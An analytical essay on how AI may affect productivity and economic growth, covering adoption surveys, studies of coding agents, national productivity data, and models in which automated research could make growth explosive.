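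An economy's growth rate can change and stay changed. The American record of steady growth can't be used to test this, because it begins after the Industrial Revolution, but British data go back further. According to Crafts, British TFP did not grow between 1760 and 1780, then grew by 0.3% a year until 1831 and by 0.75% a year until 1873. GDP growth rose from 0.6% to 2.4% a year over the same period, partly because the population was growing faster.

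Total factor productivity growth took most of a century to rise by three-quarters of a percentage point during the Industrial Revolution, and farming took thousands of years to spread. The Industrial Revolution is a better precedent than electricity for arguing that AI will have a lasting effect on growth, but a worse one for arguing that the effect will start quickly. An argument for a fast start needs other evidence, such as how quickly AI is improving.

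The comparison also depends on AI replacing most labor. Kishtainy doubts that it will, because so much of the economy is physical. He also cites tests by the economist William Nordhaus in which most of the conditions for unlimited growth were far from met. Those tests describe the economy at the time, so they are better evidence that such growth had not begun than that it never will.

Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, gives a reason AI could change the growth rate without replacing most workers. He argues that the essence of the Industrial Revolution was the "invention of a new method of invention", which sped up technological progress in the long run even though productivity grew slowly at first. This fits his finding that steam contributed almost nothing to productivity growth before 1830. He thinks AI could be the basis of another industrial revolution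 because it might make research more productive.

But computers also made research more productive. By 2000, David described them as an integral part of research and design in most organizations, yet long-run growth had not risen above 2%. So a better tool for researchers is not enough to change the growth rate. For Crafts's comparison to hold, AI would have to speed up research much more than computers did, perhaps by doing most of the work itself.

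## How fast AI is spreading and whether productivity shows it

Steam, electricity and computers all spread for years before national productivity rose. Generative AI reached the public with ChatGPT in November 2022, so economists have about four years of data on it. The figures can seem to contradict each other because some surveys count people who have tried AI, while others count daily users, businesses that use it, or businesses whose profits it has affected.

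The best recent figures for employees are in Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, and Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* gives the same measures for a year earlier. The business figure is from the Census Bureau, as reported in Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The profit figure is from a McKinsey survey described in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026).

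| Measure | Latest figure in 2026 | A year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% | 45% |
| US employees who use AI at work every day | 16% | 10% |
| US businesses that use AI | 25% | about 18% |
| Companies worldwide reporting any effect of AI on operating profit | 37% | about the same |

The Census Bureau's latest figure of 25% counts businesses that use AI for any function, even if only to write advertisements, so it does not show how many use AI in production. The bureau used to ask about AI in "producing goods or services", and Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, notes that the share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The share jumped to about 18% when the bureau began asking about any business function.

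Most American businesses are very small. In the Census data behind *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), the 18% of firms that used AI had 32% of all employees. The share of businesses using AI is now 25%, which is 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses predicted six months earlier.

According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries, over a third of whom worked for organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue. Its 37% is therefore not an American figure, and it cannot mean that more businesses profit from AI than use it. The lack of growth is still notable, because the share of large organizations expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year.

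Profit is a poor measure of AI's value to the economy. If every company in an industry cuts its costs with AI, competition can push prices down until customers get the whole gain and no company reports a higher profit. American railroads likewise earned little on their capital while saving shippers a lot of money.

### Comparison with computers and the internet

Generative AI has gained users faster than earlier digital technologies did. Delcid, Gao and Jeon (2024) report a survey in which 39.4% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI about two years after ChatGPT's launch. The internet had reached 20% after two years, and personal computers had reached 20% after three. Quality Digest reports that the figure for AI was 54.6% by August 2025. At work, AI is spreading only about as fast as personal computers did in the 1980s, according to the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI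 Adoption and Its Effects on Employment*.

These comparisons count users, and becoming a user of AI takes much less commitment than buying an early home computer did. A family that bought a computer in 1984 typically spent over a thousand dollars on it, while someone with a phone can try a chatbot for free and stop using it the next day.

Use of AI is also shallow. According to Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, fewer than 3% of work tasks have an AI adoption rate above 50%, and none is above 70%. Even in occupations where nearly everyone uses it, people use it for different parts of their jobs. In May 2026, Gallup found that 65% of employees in organizations with AI thought it had made them more productive, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how their organization works.

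Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, asked about 20,000 American workers how much time AI saves them. A third reported saving at least an hour a week, and 9% reported at least eight. If everyone in these groups saved only the minimum, the average across all workers would be 0.96 hours, or 2.4% of a 40-hour week. This would be a substantial gain if it all became extra output. But people may misjudge how much time they save, the respondents came from an online panel rather than a random sample, and workers can spend the saved time on leisure.

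### More code than finished software

Programmers are among the heaviest users of AI agents, so their work is a good place to look for effects on output. Two studies from 2026 followed programmers in their normal work, whereas the experiments behind Acemoglu's forecast used short, fixed tasks.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output within a year. The measure of output was the number of pull requests, sets of code changes submitted for review before they become part of the product. The average active developer submitted 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026.

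He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after they started using AI, and compared that with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Output rose by about 12% at first and kept rising as developers used AI more, reaching about 1.5 times its old level. The rest of the doubling came in early 2026, among both users and non-users of AI. Better models or automated reviewers could explain that later rise, but so could something unrelated to AI.

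Even the 1.5 figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two other statistical methods gave average effects of only 14% and 18%, although He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. The researchers found little sign that developers were just splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, and the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

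The extra code overwhelmed reviewers. The number of pull requests tripled, while the number of reviewers rose by half. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and AI tools reviewed 84%. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, so quality did not collapse, but this measure would miss problems that take years to appear.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied whether more code leads to more finished software. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who was similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because many developers in the same year might have been using AI without the researchers knowing.

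Demirer and colleagues estimated separate effects for three generations of AI coding tools. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types, interactive agents write code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents work on a task alone.

| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% | +34% |
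| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases (finished versions) | +10% | +20% | Not measured |

*Increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, as % of output before adoption*

Adding up each row gives the study's main results, 180% more commits but only 30% more releases. This comparison slightly exaggerates the gap because only the commit figure includes autonomous agents. Without agents, commits rose by about 145%, still far more than releases.

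The likely explanation is that people still do much of the work between writing code and releasing software. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. They also estimate that human effort has a weight of about 0.25 at each stage. If human effort stays the same, these values give

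output of a stage = [0.75 × (output of the previous stage)^(−3) + 0.25]^(−1/3)

where 1 is the level before AI. If the amount of code became unlimited, the number of files changed, which is the next stage, would rise by 59%. After the four further stages, releases would rise by only 9.5%. Autocomplete has already raised releases by about 10%, so even a perfect tool that only wrote code would add almost nothing more.

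Interactive agents raised releases by another 20%, which suggests they also help with the later stages. So the bottleneck in software has been moving as AI improves, although it has not disappeared. Demirer and colleagues call their production model highly stylized and fitted it only to the results for autocomplete, so the 9.5% is an illustration rather than a measured limit.

More releases do not necessarily mean that people get more useful software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of new apps did not rise. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. Many of these apps may be bad, or the good ones may be hard to find. The data do not cover software that companies write for their own use, where the benefits could be larger.

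The two studies disagree about why the gains grow over time. He and colleagues found that output rose with a developer's accumulated use of AI and did not rise noticeably more for AI users after new models came out. Their evidence against an effect of better models is weak, however, because few non-users were left to compare with by the time of the later models. Demirer and colleagues found that gains among early users of the agent Claude Code rose sharply after a better model appeared. If learning matters most, each company in other industries may need many months to benefit, whereas the gains could reach many companies at once if better models matter most.

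### What the national statistics show

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to a revised government estimate that Axios reported in November. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported the same month that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year before. That was at the low end of the range for the past two years. The GDP figure is one quarter's growth expressed as a yearly rate, so it is a weaker guide to the underlying trend than the productivity figure.

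Some of this growth comes from building data centers rather than from using AI. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs economists estimate annual investment in AI hardware has risen by $697 billion since 2022, an increase equal to 2.1% of GDP. Spread over four years, that would add about half a percentage point a year to GDP growth. The true contribution is smaller because many of the chips are imported, and imports do not count toward GDP.

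This investment raises GDP even if the AI turns out to be useless. Laying railroad track also raised GDP while the work lasted, but Fogel counted only what the finished railroads saved on transport. An estimate of AI's social saving should likewise count the construction boom only as a cost.

CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* that U.S. labor productivity grew about 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown 2.4% a year since 2022. It argues that AI is probably not the main reason for the increase.

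Its explanation is that companies kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021, expecting demand to recover, and have since let that surplus shrink. Output per hour rises when a company produces the same amount with fewer people, even if its technology hasn't changed. Total output has grown at about the same rate as before 2020, while growth in labor input has slowed by about 1.3 percentage points a year. In the computer boom of 1995 to 2000, by contrast, output growth rose from about 3% to 5% a year.

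A technology that replaces workers could also reduce hours without raising output, so the fall in hours alone doesn't show whether CSIS is right. But a Census Bureau survey from the winter of 2025–26 supports CSIS. When asked how AI had affected their total employment, 95.7% of businesses reported no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease.

CSIS also cites a measure of TFP from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that adjusts for how intensively companies use their workers and equipment. It grew by 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labor productivity grew by about 2.5%. This is strong evidence against a large effect from AI in that year, unless the adjustment removed some of that effect by mistake.

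The evidence from individual industries is mixed. CSIS tested six measures of industries' exposure to AI, and none predicted where productivity growth sped up. But its industry data end in 2024, when few businesses used AI and agents were much weaker, so this result is poor evidence about AI's effect in late 2026. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found that industries that adopted more AI had faster productivity growth in both Europe and the United States. They do not claim that AI caused this, since industries that were already improving may also have adopted AI sooner.

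The dispute already affects government budgets. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes economic forecasts for Congress, included a productivity gain from AI in its main forecast for the first time. The CBO estimates that lowering productivity growth by 0.1 percentage points would add about $300 billion to deficits over ten years. CSIS estimates that borrowing would rise by $2.2 trillion if the part of the recent productivity acceleration that came from shedding labor fully reversed. The $2.2 trillion corresponds to growth about 0.7 points lower, not just to removing the CBO's AI adjustment.

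### How large an effect would have to be to show

Productivity growth varies from year to year for many reasons, which can hide a real effect. Suppose its normal rate is known and random variation has a standard deviation of *s* percentage points a year. After *n* years, the average has a standard error of *s*/√*n*. If economists want an extra *g* points of growth to be at least two standard errors, they need

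*n* = (2*s*/*g*)²

The table assumes that *s* is 1.

| Extra growth from AI, percentage points a year | Years needed to detect it |
|---|---|
| 0.07 (Acemoglu's forecast) | about 800 |
| 0.6 (upper end of the OECD's forecast) | 11 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 (transformative growth) | 1 |

*Illustrative calculation*

The effect Acemoglu forecasts is too small to detect in national data, so the lack of a visible effect cannot confirm his forecast over the others. The 2.4% time savings that Lazer and colleagues found would also be hard to see. Even if workers turned all of it into output, it would have added only about 0.6 percentage points a year to output growth since ChatGPT's launch.

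The real waiting times are longer than those in the table. The normal growth rate is uncertain, and a disturbance such as companies shedding extra workers can last for several years, so the errors do not average out as quickly as the formula assumes. Official figures can also miss improvements in quality and the investment in reorganization behind the J-curve.

A large gain in one industry can also be hard to see in the national total. Jones and Tonetti put software at about 2% of the economy. If the whole industry became 30% more productive, the national gain under Hulten's theorem would be only 0.6%, spread over the years the change took.

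A transformative effect would be much harder to miss. Even if AI caused the whole rise in productivity growth from 1.3% to 2.4%, it would have added only 1.1 percentage points a year. Including the 0.3 points missing from official figures between 2004 and 2017 would raise this to 1.4, still less than two points. AI could have added more only if something else, such as trade barriers, had slowed productivity at the same time, or if companies were investing much more in unmeasured reorganization than before. So AI has probably not had a transformative effect yet. But these figures mostly describe earlier models and shallow use, so they don't limit how large its effect could be in the 2030s.

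### Which causes of delay still apply

The spread of AI use shows that office work largely no longer has to wait for new equipment and networks, one of the things that delayed earlier technologies. Heavy use can still be expensive. At the company that He and colleagues studied, which had no new equipment to install, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months.

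Reorganization still takes time. The software company needed ten months to reach its target, even with skilled staff, no limits on spending and a clear order from management. Its developers gained 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, and the 12% gain could be due to chance. Owners of old steam-powered factories had a similar problem with electric motors. Most employers are not as far along, and only 26% of the employees Gallup surveyed in August 2026 had heard a clear plan for AI from their organization.

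Liability probably slows the adoption of AI more in some industries than in others. A software company can let AI approve code and reverse a bad change the next day, while a hospital may not be able to undo a wrong treatment and can be sued for it. In the survey by Lazer and colleagues, 74% of workers in information and technology saved at least an hour a week with AI, compared with 26% in health care. Liability may explain only part of this difference, because much of health care is also physical work. AI cannot take over most physical work until companies build and install suitable machines, which could take as long as it did for earlier technologies.

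Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for slow adoption in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from the spread of those products through society. They argue that products can spread only as fast as people, organizations and laws change, so AI's economic effects will take decades even if its abilities improve quickly. They expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous.

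They also objected to comparisons with the personal computer that count users and ignore hours of use. They pointed out that when about 40% of American adults used generative AI, it was involved in only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. The 2026 surveys largely support them, since daily use is still far less common than occasional use.

In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied that adoption in risky fields was already fast. Doctors and lawyers had started using chatbots for serious work without waiting for their institutions' approval. This is a good argument against expecting rules to keep AI out of a profession, but a doctor can ask a chatbot for a second opinion without the hospital reorganizing how it works. In Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, productivity gains depend mostly on such reorganization.

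A stronger objection is that more capable AI may need less reorganization. A company has to redesign its work around a tool that does one step of a task, but it could hire an agent that completes whole projects much as it hires a contractor. New companies could also use agents from the start and take customers from slower rivals. The growing effect of coding agents on later stages of production partly supports this objection, but the overloaded reviewers show that people can remain a bottleneck even in a company that is eager to change.

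Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore more convincing for hospitals, schools and large established companies over the next several years than for software or for businesses built around AI. It is weakest for AI companies' own research, because developers can use a new model before anyone else has access to it.

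## When automated research could make growth explosive

A social saving measures a technology's value in one year, with all other technology held fixed. This was a reasonable simplification for railroads, because locomotives could not be used to design better ones. The simplification fails for AI if companies can use AI to invent new technology, or if AI can do people's work so well that companies can buy more labor the way they buy more machines.

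Suppose an AI system costs $1 million and saves a chipmaker $200,000 a year in engineers' pay. A cost-saving estimate counts the $200,000. But if the system also designs a chip that halves the price of the next AI system, the chipmaker can buy two for the same money and use both to design the next chip. The estimate leaves out these later gains.

In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) trace much of the disagreement among economists to this omission. Acemoglu studies how machines replace labor in existing tasks, while Jones has studied how AI could speed up the discovery of new ideas. In 2024 Jones explored growth of 10% a year as a thought experiment, not a prediction.

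### Machines that can do all the work

A factory owner who keeps buying machines today eventually runs short of people to operate them, so each extra machine adds less than the one before. Trammell and Korinek consider what happens when machines can do everything that workers do in production, including building more machines. An extra machine then adds as much as the first one did, and growth depends on how quickly machines can pay for more machines:

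growth rate = (share of output invested × a machine's yearly output as a share of its cost) − share of machines that wear out each year

For example, if a $100,000 machine produces $100,000 of goods a year, its owners invest 20% of that output in more machines, and 5% of machines wear out each year, the economy grows by 15% a year. The table gives other cases.

| A machine's yearly output, % of its cost | 20% of output invested | 40% of output invested |
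|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3% | 11% |
| 100% | 15% | 35% |
| 200% | 35% | 75% |

*Illustrative growth rates if machines do all the work and 5% wear out each year*

The 3% in the first row is about the normal growth rate of the American economy, including population growth. Jones and Tonetti assume that Americans invest 20% of output and that the capital stock is worth two and a half years of output, so capital produces 40% of its value each year. Full automation therefore does not guarantee fast growth. Either the machines must also be cheap compared with what they produce, or people must save much more. The machines must also last. If 20% of them wore out each year, the 15% in the table would fall to zero.

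All these growth rates are constant. If better technology also makes the machines more productive, the growth rate keeps rising, which is explosive growth in the strict sense. Trammell and Korinek describe robots that double in number in the first year and triple in the second.

Natural resources would slow this down. If land, energy and minerals earn 5% of all income and machines earn the other 95%, then

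growth = TFP growth + 0.95 × growth in machines

In the long run the number of machines grows as fast as output, so output growth equals TFP growth divided by 0.05, the share of income that doesn't go to capital. With TFP growth of 1% a year, output would grow by 20% a year. If capital's share were about a third, as it is now, output would grow by only 1.5% a year.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that resources earn 5% of income. If they earned 20%, growth would be 5% instead of 20%. Trammell and Korinek think a serious resource shortage is a long way off, because the share is below 5% and not rising noticeably, and people use less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the Earth. But the share has been stable in an economy that grows by a few percent a year, and it could rise quickly if the number of machines doubled every few years and mines and power stations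 did not keep up.

This process could start before machines can do every job. If machines could do all the work of making more machines, their numbers could multiply while schools and restaurants still depended on people. How much consumers gained would then depend on how well the extra machines could make up for the shortage of people in those services.

Even if robots never improve, they will eventually become cheaper than workers if wages keep rising and the cost of a robot stays the same. This is a good reason to expect this kind of automation at some point, if such robots are possible, but we can't use it to predict when. Trammell and Korinek looked for early signs in the supply chains for robots and computers and found little evidence that it had begun.

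### When AI does the research

AI may be able to do most research while people still do most of the building, cooking and nursing. Research could then speed up even if production still needed workers. The usual model of research has two opposing forces. More researchers make more discoveries, but each discovery leaves harder problems for the next one:

growth rate of technology = constant × (research effort)^*λ* / (level of technology)^*β*

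*λ* measures how much research speeds up with extra effort, and *β* measures how quickly problems get harder. With human researchers, progress slows unless the number of researchers keeps growing, and that number can't grow faster than the population forever.

AI changes this because better technology can supply more researchers. If research effort rises in proportion to technology, the growth rate of technology is proportional to (level of technology)^(*λ* − *β*). The growth rate keeps rising if *λ* is greater than *β*, so that *λ*/*β* is above one. This ratio is the return to research, the percentage improvement in technology that 1% more effort eventually brings.

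The next table shows what happens when technology doubles and research effort doubles with it. It uses *λ* = 1 and returns that Trammell and Korinek cite.

| Field | Return to research | How much harder research gets | New growth rate of technology, compared with the old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | 1/3 | 8 times | 0.25 |
| Whole economy, if researchers' average ability had not fallen | 3/5 | 3.2 times | 0.63 |
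| Computer chips | 5 | 1.15 times | 1.7 |

For the economy as a whole, automated research would slow down because problems get harder faster than AI can add researchers. The 3/5 allows for the possibility that researchers' average ability has fallen as their number has grown. An AI company can avoid this by running many copies of its best model.

Chips are the exception because their performance has grown about five times as fast as the number of people working on them. But if chipmakers also benefited from inventions in other industries, some of that progress did not come from their own research, and the return on chip research is lower than five.

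Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* estimates that the return to research on AI software is above one, as it is for chips. If so, the first systems that can fully automate AI development could produce dramatically better ones within months, without more computing power.

Automated research could also cause a temporary boom, even if the return is only a third. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as a human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, about as many as there are human researchers in the world. The total computing power of Nvidia's chips has been doubling about every ten months. At that rate, the number of virtual researchers would grow 12-fold in three years. Such a boom could last long enough for AI to invent the robots that would then automate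 production.

### The condition for an explosion

Research and production can also reinforce each other. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), better technology in one field helps research in others, and higher output pays for more of the chips that AI runs on.

We can derive a simplified version of their condition by considering a 1% rise in the amount of AI labor. Let *f* be the share of an activity's labor tasks that AI does, and *r* the return to research in a field.

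- AI software improves by *f* × *r* percent, because its researchers get more help.
- Chips improve by *f* × *r* percent, with their own values of *f* and *r*.
- Other technology also improves by *f* × *r* percent. Output rises by this amount divided by labor's share of income, because people invest part of the gain in more capital.
- AI workers in production raise output by another *f* percent.

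Better software, better chips and more money to buy chips all increase the amount of AI labor again. Growth is explosive if this second increase is larger than the first:

*f*(software) × *r*(software) + *f*(chips) × *r*(chips) + *f*(other) × *r*(other) / labor's share + *f*(production) > 1

Suppose the return is 1 for software, 5 for chips and 1/3 for other technology, and labor's share is two-thirds. If AI does the same share *f* of tasks everywhere, the left side is (1 + 5 + 0.5 + 1) × *f*, or 7.5*f*, and growth is explosive if *f* is above about 13%.

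Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, find that the threshold is also 13% in the fuller model. In that model, they find that automating a task in chip research has about ten times as much effect on whether growth explodes as automating a task in the production of final goods, compared with five times in the simplified version.

Below the threshold, growth rises more and more steeply as AI takes over more tasks. When AI automates 8% of tasks, each round of the feedback is 60% as large as the one before, and all the rounds together are 2.5 times as large as the first. Davidson and colleagues find that this much automation would roughly double long-run growth. Automating another 5% of tasks would make growth explosive.

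In their best-known simulation, AI does all the research on AI software and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years. Growth explodes in this case because the left side of the simplified condition is 1 + 0.25 + 0.025 + 0.05, or about 1.3. Most of that total comes from software research, so the result depends heavily on the return to that research. If the return were 0.6 instead of 1, the total would be 0.93 and growth would not explode.

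The return for software is hard to measure. Forethought compares improvements in AI software with the number of human researchers, but those researchers also had much more computing power for their experiments each year. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity has doubled every seven months since 2022. If the extra computing power produced part of the progress, the comparison overstates the return to extra researchers alone.

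The 13% threshold also depends on an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks. With that value, AI can partly make up for a shortage of human work in some tasks by doing more of the others. Jones and Tonetti's historical data count against this assumption. If the elasticity were one and all tasks were equally important, capital's share of income would have risen from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, in line with their estimates of the share of tasks that machines do. It rose only from 35% to 42%. The estimates of automated tasks come from a chatbot, but they would have to be very wrong to explain the gap.

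Davidson and colleagues agree that bottlenecks matter. If the elasticity is below one, AI workers become so plentiful that adding more hardly raises output, and the growth they cause fades. They show that growth can still be explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough to offset this. They present the six-year figure, which ignores bottlenecks, as a rough illustration, and note that an economy just above the threshold could take many decades to reach very fast growth.

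### A slower explosion with weak links

Jones and Tonetti simulate the same kind of feedback with an elasticity of 0.3. In their model, new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and higher output pays for more research. They run the model with two sets of numbers.

In the first scenario, AI continues the historical pattern of automation in private business. Machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people and initially take over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year. Annual growth in income per person rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and in 2060 people are 13% richer than they would have been with steady growth. In an earlier version, which Agrawal and colleagues cite, they were 19% richer after 40 years.

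In the second scenario, the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has. Machines improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people and at first take on 4% of the remaining tasks each year. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060.

Their condition for an explosion is similar to that of Davidson and colleagues, because it also compares the strength of the feedback with one. They give an approximate formula:

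feedback = (0.5 + 1.43 × yearly automation rate) / 3

The 0.5 is how much they assume people improve each year, in percent, and the 3 is the initial growth of total output. The 1.43 comes from the elasticity, as 1/(1 − 0.3). Automation of 4% a year gives a feedback of about 2, well above one, while 1.7% a year gives 0.98.

That second value is very close to the threshold. By this formula, automation of 1.75% a year instead of 1.7% would eventually make growth explode. Nobody can measure automation that precisely, so the simulation is weak evidence that growth will stay finite if automation follows its historical pattern. It is better evidence that any acceleration would be slow. Even with feedback just below one, the model's growth rate would take centuries to get close to its limit of 19% a year.

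Both simulations also depend on whether people remain necessary for some tasks. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people themselves improve. If machines can eventually do everything, income becomes infinite even on the historical pattern. On that pattern, though, the two growth paths look the same for the next 75 years, so no one could tell from the statistics of the 2020s or 2030s which path the economy was on.

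The 2060 date also needs correcting, because the fast simulation begins in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, and the American economy has not grown that fast since then. It is more useful to count from the year the whole economy starts automating like the computer industry. The explosion takes about 40 years from that point, so if the automation began in 2027, income would become infinite in the late 2060s.

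The table compares the assumptions behind the three simulations.

| | Davidson and colleagues | Jones and Tonetti, historical pattern | Jones and Tonetti, like computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Automation | All AI software research and 5% of other tasks | Initially 1.7% of remaining tasks a year | Initially 4% of remaining tasks a year |
| Return to research | Much higher for chips than for other technology | 1/3 for all ideas | 1/3 for all ideas |
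| Result | Infinite output within six years | Growth of 2.5% in 2075 | Infinite income after about 40 years |

The six-year and 40-year figures also have different starting points. Davidson and colleagues start with AI already doing all software research, while Jones and Tonetti include the decades it takes to automate the remaining tasks. This difference explains some of the gap, and Jones and Tonetti's lower elasticity explains much of the rest.

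### How many researchers can work at once

These models all assume that more researchers always speed up research, even if each one adds less than the last. Trammell (2026) questions this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A second identical factory doubles the output of goods, but a second research team that makes the same discovery as the first adds no new discovery. More researchers help only if they can divide up the work and combine the results.

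Some steps also have to wait for others. For example, an AI company might need two months to design an improvement and four months to train a model that uses it. If AI cut the design time to zero, the company could complete three rounds a year instead of two. A million more virtual researchers would not shorten the four months unless they found a faster way to train or test the model.

Trammell therefore adds a limit on how much research effort an organization can use at once. Better tools can raise the limit, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents. There are then three possible outcomes:

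- If the limit rises at least as fast as the research effort, the usual models are right.
- If it rises more slowly than the effort but faster than technology itself, growth still explodes, but later.
- If it rises only fast enough to support steady growth, automated research may raise the growth rate once, without making it accelerate indefinitely.

We can't tell from historical data on research which outcome is likely. Trammell and Korinek note that studies estimate only the ratio of *λ* to *β*, and different pairs of values can have the same ratio. In the simple model where technology supplies its own researchers, technology becomes infinite after 1/((*λ* − *β*) × initial growth rate) years. The table applies this formula to a technology that initially improves by 40% a year.

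| *λ* | *β* | Return to research | Years until technology becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 5 | 31 |

*Illustrative calculation*

The return is five in every row, but the time varies tenfold. An explosion that is possible in principle can still take decades if extra researchers add little because they get in each other's way.

Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because a new copy can start with everything the others know, without years of training. But Trammell notes that copies share biases, so a hundred copies of Einstein might have made slower progress on quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did together. He expects AI teams to become more diverse, and he still thinks automated research will probably lead to an explosion. He mainly argues against being confident about when it will happen.

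He also proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem and measuring how much faster they solve it. Anthropic's staff have already run into a limit on using more agents, since they don't have time to read everything their agents write. But that limit comes from human supervision, which fully automated research would not need.

AI research may also need information that comes only from using products in the real world, in which case discoveries could not get far ahead of the economy. Companies may also have less reason to invest in research if a rival will soon replace whatever they invent. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) shows in a model that this threat can push companies toward small, safe improvements once AI does enough of the research. Total progress in the model can still speed up because the small improvements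 come more often, so the threat is a weaker limit than the need to run experiments one after another.

### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

AI companies are the best place to look for the feedback in these growth models, because they can use each new AI system before anyone else. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, but Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organizational investment.

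AI may have contributed to progress even if the index stayed steady, because research on AI may be getting harder and progress might have slowed without AI's help. But explosive growth requires AI's contribution to outweigh the increasing difficulty by enough to make progress accelerate, and DeepMind did not find such an acceleration.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, gave a different impression in an interview published on November 29. The News International reported that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in DeepMind's recent gains. The two statements may be compatible, since AI could be a major factor without speeding up the overall trend. Something may also have changed in the weeks between them. The October finding is stronger evidence because it rests on a measured trend, while an executive has commercial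 reasons to sound optimistic.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested a narrower skill, choosing the right experiments. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for every participant. Compared with the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts, Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently. AI models' efficiency on these tasks has doubled about every three months since December 2025, which implies that the best models then were about a quarter as efficient as the experts.

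This matters because many people expected judgment to be one of the last parts of research AI could do. Agrawal and colleagues assume that effective judgment across the full range of scientific tasks will remain hard for AI for about ten years. They would regard even a rise in long-run growth from 2% to 4% as transformational. *TasteVal* weakens their assumption about judgment for AI research, where a computer can run the experiments and score the results. It is much weaker evidence about medicine, where a clinical trial takes years no matter how well it is designed.

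The experiment also doesn't show that AI research as a whole is 2.3 times as fast. It covered only eight tasks, and a company also has to decide which problems are worth working on, train large AI models and check that they are safe. The trend can't continue for long on the same tasks, because each needs some minimum amount of computing. Still, if computing power is the main limit on AI research, choosing experiments 2.3 times as efficiently is like having 2.3 times as many chips for them. AI has probably begun to provide the kind of help that the models require, but the evidence doesn't yet show that this help is strong enough to accelerate progress.

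The lack of acceleration in GDP is weaker evidence. If AI research speeds up before production does, national statistics would show little change until shortly before very rapid growth began. The theory is therefore hard to test with ordinary economic data, and measurements inside AI companies are more useful.

### Forecasts of capabilities and forecasts of growth

Most published forecasts are about when AI will reach some level of ability. The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its timelines in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), mainly because of an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. Its 2027 forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

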